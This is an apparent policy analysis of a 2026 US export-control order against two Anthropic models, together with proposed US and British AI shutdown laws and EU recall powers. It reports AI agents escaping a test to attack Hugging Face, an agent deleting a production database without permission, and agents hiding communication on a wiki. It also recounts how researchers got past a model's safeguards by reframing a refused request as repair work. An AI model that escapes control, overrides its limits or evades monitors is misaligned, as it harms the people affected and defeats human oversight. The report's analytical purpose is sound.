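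Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted access to the models without ordering a shutdown. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his requirement that Anthropic obtain a license before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and gave no reasons. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the rule covered some of Anthropic's own employees.

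Americans in the United States could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Its older models stayed online. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, the company might have been able to comply without cutting off Americans.

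### How the models came back

Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than suing. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued daily. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 US institutions on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. His letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Semafor also reported an American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

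The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public and stayed that way. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign partners could have it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, remained limited to vetted partners in September.

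To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The government has not published the criteria it used to decide that the problem was solved.

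### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this under the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau often imposes a new restriction by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately.

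The bureau had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to nearly every foreigner in the world.

The order could apply to people within the country because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California may need a license to give restricted chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

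Handing someone a model's weights would fit this doctrine fairly well, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a request over the internet and get an answer back. The legal dispute is about whether that exchange counts as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. He noted that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled. To justify blocking all foreign access on that theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent the dangerous answers. He was much less sure that remote use of a model is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over the internet, and in January 2026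 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* could draw on the letter's text, and it made a detailed case against the order. Lutnick had cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He did not explain which of these uses the models enabled, or why the restriction should also apply to everyone else.

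The essay argues mainly from the word "release", which the bureau said in 2016 does not cover merely potential access to technology, because the technology itself stays hidden. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, since a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, and the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. The essay also rejects the theory that the model's answers are the controlled technology, because Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any dangerous outputs.

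Although their conclusions differ, both analyses treat the weights as the clearest thing to control and doubt that the law covers remote use. The published letter weakened the argument Rozenshtein had found plausible, because that argument depended on specific dangerous answers. It is also hard to see how a rule about Russian or Chinese military intelligence justifies cutting off a Canadian law firm.

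A court may not settle soon whether the order was legal. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel it. According to Rasser, the company argued that no law the government could plausibly cite gave it the power to issue the order. The company also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

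Even if the order was lawful, export-control law would be a poor tool against loss of control, because it governs who may receive a technology, not whether it may run. Anthropic could have kept both models running for its American staff. Such an order would largely fail to cover an AI agent that escaped from an internal test and attacked American computers. Rozenshtein adds that restricting the weights could shut out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix the problem.

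### The evidence of a bypass

Both sides accept that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagree about how dangerous it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic replied that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence.

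Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the models software containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and argues that no company could block it without making its model worse at fixing software.

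Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same material that Moussouris describes, since a common way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. Anthropic reports that all the other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little.

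The public evidence suggests the order was a false alarm, or at least far out of proportion to the danger, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert to whom Anthropic gave the paper. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders check either side's account.

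Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reported. When a representative asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 people. Kessler also confirmed the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve "is informed" letters.

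The lack of review mattered more because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In August, a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures, as reported in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This history makes it reasonable to suspect that the June order was retaliation, but does not prove it. Later in June, the administration also pressed OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners.

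### The harm to defenders and customers

On June 14, more than 100 security professionals, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asked the government to lift the order. They argued that defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. SC Media reports that they also called the models "not uniquely good" at this work and said that others, including a Chinese model that anyone can download, had similar abilities. This weakens the government's case for the order, but also the professionals' case for lifting it, since defenders could have switched to those other models.

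The loss was probably greatest for the Glasswing partners, who had Mythos 5, a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says it is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing it stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. Ordinary customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. Legion nevertheless told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

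None of the critics say how many flaws went unfixed, whether any attack succeeded as a result, or how much money customers lost. The government has not identified any attack that the order prevented.

Some of the cost may come later, if customers abroad stop relying on American models. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls have repeatedly encouraged buyers to find other suppliers, citing satellites and encryption. Five senators pointed out in an August letter that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise shows at most what some investors expected.

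### The missing standard

Ten days before the order that took the models offline, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Anthropic had given the government early access to Fable 5, and government testers had spent weeks probing its safeguards. This cooperation did not protect the company, and no published rule specified what kind of bypass would lead to a ban.

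In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standard of evidence he had applied and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's answer in July did not settle whether Lutnick had followed that process, because Kessler compared "is informed" letters with ordinary license applications.

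On August 3, in the letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the senators were still asking for the standards, the responsible officials and an appeal process. They also asked how the government would distinguish an isolated bypass from an ability that creates unacceptable risk. Kessler had told the House that he expected more rules on releases of advanced models, though he doubted that more regulation meant more security. He said that companies that stayed out of the voluntary program now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

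## What powers would the proposed US and British laws create?

On July 23, 2026, about six weeks after the Commerce Department's order took two Anthropic models offline, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow down or stop their systems in an emergency. In Britain, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed earlier by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would create a power to shut down whole data centers. Neither proposal has become law, and both have gaps that their supporters' descriptions do not mention.

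### Who would decide, and which companies would have to obey

Under the US bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the agency that can already have federal civilian computers disconnected. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The President would not have to declare an emergency, and no judge would have to approve the order beforehand.

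The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

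The conditions depend on who operates a system, so a cloud provider that sells access to another company's model could meet them, but a landlord that only rents space and electricity to an AI company would not.

The bill is less clear about whether it covers new and unreleased models. The revenue must come from "such technology". If that means one particular model, the law would not have covered Anthropic's Fable 5 when the government acted against it, because the model was released in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended that. If the phrase means a company's large AI systems in general, a company that qualifies through its older products could also receive orders about a model it has never released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the narrower view that the bill covers only systems offered to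 third parties. The difference matters for cases like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

CISA might be able to settle the question itself. The bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after. CISA must consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how companies make the weights available.

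Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an interview summarized by his office in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like after release. That description is fair, but the bill would leave a large class of systems uncovered.

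### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
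- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the second kind of incident requires deaths or economic losses, and the definition of loss of control could cover quite ordinary failures. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, then wrote that it should have asked first. If the underlying model was expensive enough to qualify, the deletion could count as a covered incident. The Secretary could then act against a model with millions of users, limited mainly by a requirement that the action be proportionate.

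In another respect the trigger is narrow, because officials can issue an emergency order only after an incident has happened. The section on emergency orders does not mention "credible risk". That phrase appears only in the provisions on the shutdown equipment companies must maintain, where it describes when a company's graduated measures should apply. This limit may matter little if officials catch a model hiding its abilities, since the concealment is itself an incident and they could act before anyone got hurt. It would matter more if a test showed that a model could help attack the power grid, or if intelligence agencies learned that someone was about to steal a model. The danger might then be serious, but no covered incident would have occurred.

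Supporters have described the bill as more preventive than its emergency section is. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Lieu's own article also refers to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". Under the emergency section, the Secretary need only "determine" that the incident occurred, with no required degree of certainty and no forecast of catastrophe.

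### What the Secretary could order

An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could require a company to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The list is open-ended, so the Secretary could presumably also order throttling.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the system has been running. It would also have to notify operators and users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. With the weights preserved, the company could restore the model later and investigators could study it.

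Lieu describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's rules on technical capability come close to this. CISA would have to consider requiring companies to prepare a range of measures, from throttling to disabling a single ability to a full shutdown. One measure is to move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which could greatly reduce the collateral harm. But the emergency section does not require the Secretary to try less restrictive measures first or to weigh the harm to hospitals or utilities, although CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the capability rules.

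An emergency order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. Unlike Representative Eshoo's communications bill, it would not require Congress to approve an extension. The Secretary would only have to send Congress a report explaining the incident and the action taken, with no deadline for doing so.

The rules requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability would be due 90 days after enactment. CISA's voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would be due 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build that capability before seeing the standards.

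Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Moran has introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, with a seven-day limit. For the most serious incidents, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to notify Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Both company deadlines are too long for the Secretary to rely on company reports in a fast-moving attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

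### Challenging or defying an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The court could probably pause the order while it considered the case, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no standard for reviewing the Secretary's evidence.

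Only the company that received the order could use these procedures. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would need another legal basis to challenge an order. The bill provides no compensation to anyone.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. These penalties far exceed the fines under section 706 of the Communications Act. For a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for 25 days of defiance would equal a year's revenue. The Secretary could impose a penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing, but could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to enforce the order.

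One clause could weaken the duty to maintain a working switch. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, but read literally, it could also excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within those 30 days.

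The public might learn little about the evidence. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and the bill does not require the Secretary to make the report to Congress public. Outsiders could therefore have as much trouble judging an order as they had in June.

### Would the bill have covered the 2026 incidents?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic. The bill's text gives reasons to doubt both claims.

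A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to pursue advanced hacking. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into systems during cybersecurity testing.

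The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI's did not include Hugging Face's computers. But OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion essay in CyberScoop, concludes that the bill excludes the scenarios that prompted it.

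Some exclusion makes sense because researchers provoke dangerous behavior on purpose, and a company that had to report every instance might run fewer tests. Congress could protect this testing and still cover an escape by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test.

The emergency power would probably not have covered the June order either. Nobody alleged that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused deaths or large losses, and the Amazon researchers' work was arguably structured testing. The Secretary would have had to stretch the definition of loss of control to cover a model that did what its users asked. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, because the bill does not limit export-control law.

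The bill would be weakest against a copy outside the developer's control, such as the agent in the earlier example, where a mid-sized firm retrained a leading model. The bill covers the original developer, which cannot reach the copy. It does not cover the firm, which earns too little, or the data center's owner, which does not operate the model. The Secretary could not use the bill to order the owner to cut the power or a network company to disconnect the building. Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it, and that criticism seems right in a case like this.

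### Amendment NC12 and the British bill

The British bill that Sobel wants to amend is mainly about ordinary cybersecurity. The government introduced it in November 2025 to update 2018 rules that protect essential services such as water and health care. The bill would extend those rules to large data centers and let ministers direct regulated organizations to take specific steps against a cyber threat to national security, such as isolating a high-risk system. That power might cover a data center hosting a runaway AI system, but it was not designed for that purpose.

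NC12 would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center or the AI systems in it. The powers would exist only if ministers wrote those regulations, and because the amendment uses the word "may", they could choose not to.

To use the powers, the Secretary of State would need "reasonable grounds to believe" three things. A relevant network or information system has suffered a "security or operational compromise". An AI system in a data center caused the compromise or contributed to it. And the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, which means a reasonable likelihood of one of the following:

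- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant damage to Britain's national security, defense or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The amendment sets a fairly low standard of proof but a high standard of severity. The minister could act without proving that AI was responsible or waiting for people to die. The deletion of one company's database would not be severe enough, though it might be under the US bill. The amendment also covers "non-autonomous" uses of AI, so it could apply to criminals who attacked hospitals using a model that followed their instructions.

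Like the US bill, NC12 applies only after something has gone wrong. A minister who learned that an AI system was preparing an attack could not act until it had compromised a relevant system. The amendment may also not cover unreleased models, because the AI system must be "used or deployed", which NC12 defines as available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that escaped from a company's private test might not meet that definition, even if it was attacking the National Health Service.

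NC12 covers the practical side of carrying out an order in much more detail. The regulations would have to require data center operators to install any equipment they needed to comply, set up secure channels for receiving instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. This preparation would make it much easier for officials to reach operators and work with them during an attack. Before reopening after a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another.

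NC12 could cause more collateral harm than the US bill because it allows data-center shutdowns. The minister could choose to shut down just the AI system, but the amendment does not expressly require trying that first. It also sets no time limit on a shutdown.

Within seven days, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report explaining the reasons for the order and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament would not have to approve the order, but having to explain it publicly within a week might make a minister more careful. Ministers would also have to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including attacks by hostile states and systems that could escape human oversight.

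An operator that failed to meet the requirements on equipment, communications, exercises or reopening would commit an offense. The regulations could let the Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary had designated, close the premises or turn off the systems directly if that person reasonably believed that such an offense had happened or was about to happen. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and award compensation.

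The amendment guarantees this route to the High Court only after the government uses those enforcement powers, and it does not mention a court application against the original shutdown direction. An operator that obeyed immediately might have to seek ordinary judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the minister acted lawfully, and compensation would be harder to get. As drafted, NC12 offers a clearer remedy to an operator that the government suspects of an offense than to one that cooperates, though the regulations could fix this.

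Eleven other MPs signed NC12: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. The House of Commons had not considered it by early June 2026. Members of the House of Lords have also argued for a shutdown power, but the government rejected it in September. Other amendments to the bill concerned risky suppliers (August) and AI cyber incidents (October). Without government support, a shutdown power has little chance of becoming law through a government bill.

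### The arguments over a statutory power

Lieu's main argument is that the government will intervene in an emergency whether or not Congress prepares for one. He disagrees with people who think the June order proved that officials already have the tools they need. He says officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined risk thresholds or intermediate steps, and the history of that order supports him. His bill would at least name the responsible official, provide a route to court and require a report to Congress, though its own thresholds need work.

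He also compares a shutdown order to a product recall. US agencies can remove contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars from the market, so he sees no reason to exempt AI. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows a weakness in the bill, which would make the Secretary wait for a covered incident even though regulators can recall a car with faulty brakes before anyone crashes. A shutdown may also be harder to cope with than a toy recall, because a business that has built a model into its daily operations may have no immediate replacement.

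Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and what would justify using it. The US bill specifies who decides. It is vaguer about what could be shut off, because the status of unreleased models is uncertain. Its definition of loss of control is so broad that it gives little guidance on what would justify an order. NC12 is clearer about how severe the danger must be, but leaves more of the detail to later regulations.

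The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that a kill switch would not stop an out-of-control AI system and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. In its hypothetical example, a system has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The essay calls for lawmakers to require rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

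A law that relies on the developer to carry out the order has a real problem if the developer is locked out. But this seems to be a reason to put the switch where the AI system cannot reach it, and to have someone in the data center who can cut the power. NC12 comes closer to this than the US bill does. Testing and secure design would make an emergency less likely, but officials would still need a way to respond if those measures failed.

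CyberScoop's essay compares the proposed switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The essay argues that a mandatory AI kill switch would also give attackers a new target, and that a successful attack could take down banks, power grids and water systems that had come to depend on AI agents.

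The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly convincing, because the chip gave the government its own means of access, while the US bill would leave the switch with the company and let the government order its use. Developers that run their own models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so a legal requirement might add little new risk for them. The risk would grow if CISA's rules led them to build remote controls into products that customers run themselves, or to connect the controls to systems that outsiders could reach.

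The essay also objects that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of danger. They are, since a cheap system can do serious harm. But limits based on them are easy to check and spare small companies the expense of complying. CISA could also revise the limits, though the essay complains that the agency would have too much discretion. Congress could reduce that discretion by writing narrower definitions, but it would then have to amend the law more often as AI changed.

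Foreign customers may be harder to reassure. CyberScoop's essay raises doubts about whether governments would want to run American AI agents if their developers had to keep a remote kill switch ready. The worry predates the bill. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A published procedure might reassure some customers more than another unexplained letter from the Commerce Department. But the bill has no special protections for foreign users, and it would leave the older powers in place.

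Moran argues that dependable control would help the industry, and Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not slow how companies build their models. They cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the question was about the companies' ability to stop their systems. Some of those voters might object to giving the Homeland Security Secretary the power to order a shutdown.

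### Prospects in Congress

At the end of November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Lieu will be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats have elected him chairman of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that on December 1 he expected Democratic control of the House to bring more hearings and votes on AI, and planned to release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. The Senate and the President would still have to agree to any bill.

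Other proposals could compete for lawmakers' attention. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risk management, outside audits and incident reporting. Much of the debate is over whether federal rules should override stricter state laws, and Lieu opposes such an override. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, so the same dispute could delay it.

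The table compares the emergency powers in the two texts.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State, once regulations confer the power |
| Trigger | A determination that a covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
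| Target | Large companies that operate costly AI systems and offer them to others | Data centers, or AI systems in them that serve the public or essential services |
| Duration | No limit | No limit; operators must report and take preventive measures before reopening |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, without pausing the order; D.C. Circuit within 60 days; report to Congress with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days, followed by a debate if possible; High Court application against enforcement action |

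## Who holds such powers elsewhere, and do they reach across borders?

British ministers could probably shut down a data center under a 2004 emergency law, even without Amendment NC12. India and China have powers to cut off networks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers take AI models off the EU market. Nearly all of these powers stop at the border. A government that found a dangerous system running abroad would usually need help from another government or from the company that built it.

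### Britain's emergency laws

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the UK government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice. If waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister or another senior minister can make them alone.

Ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is "about to occur", that new rules are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. An emergency includes anything that threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI attack on the power grid would easily qualify. Ministers could act before any damage occurred, whereas under NC12 they would have to wait for a compromise. A model that had merely deceived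 its developers would be harder to fit, because someone would have to explain how the deception threatened serious damage.

The regulations can let officials give orders, ban activities, and confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. These powers would cover suspending a model, closing a data center or disconnecting a region. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights, and judges can strike them down. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them, though ministers can make new ones.

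Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, relying on other laws instead. They may make emergency regulations only if existing legislation would be too slow, too uncertain or too weak. For networks, ministers already have powers under section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003*, which has far fewer safeguards.

Under section 132, a Secretary of State needs "reasonable grounds for believing" that action is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The minister instructs Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must then suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network, a communications service or "associated facilities". The suspension has no time limit unless the order sets one. The company can object only after Ofcom has acted, and Parliament has no vote. Ofcom can also make the company compensate its customers for the suspension.

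It is unclear whether a data center is an "associated facility". The Act defines the term elsewhere in its text to include facilities that support services delivered over a network, which arguably covers a data center running a chatbot. The question resembles the dispute over "wire communication" in section 706 of the US Communications Act, but British ministers would not have to proclaim a threat of war before acting.

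### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU has a power written specifically for AI. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different kinds of task) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission acts through its AI Office and, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains, has exclusive authority to enforce the rules for these models.

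The article calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Oddly, the text sets a clearer standard for requesting measures to reduce a risk than for requesting withdrawal or recall, which are more severe. Before the Commission requests risk-reduction measures, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one with large effects across the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

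The Commission is likely to move slowly towards ordering a recall. *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and demand access that can include source code. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments that the Commission can make binding. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes less formal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice".

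The European Commission gave itself a faster way to act against AI providers shortly before its enforcement powers began on August 2. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows urgent interim measures against a provider, which can include keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider broke the AI Act.

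This route requires a violation as well as a danger. That may not be much of an obstacle, since providers of the most advanced models must take measures against loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes. But a company could take every reasonable precaution and still lose control of its system. A company could also challenge the interim power, because the regulation is based on two clauses of the AI Act that require the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions emergency bans.

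A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the EU's general rules, a provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding order and to pause it while they decide. Article 93 does not limit how long a restriction can last.

The Commission has mostly asked questions so far. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to August 24. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He spoke after OpenAI's agents had used an Austrian university wiki as a message board. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter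 #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. An open letter from several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the AI Act, up to removing models from the market.

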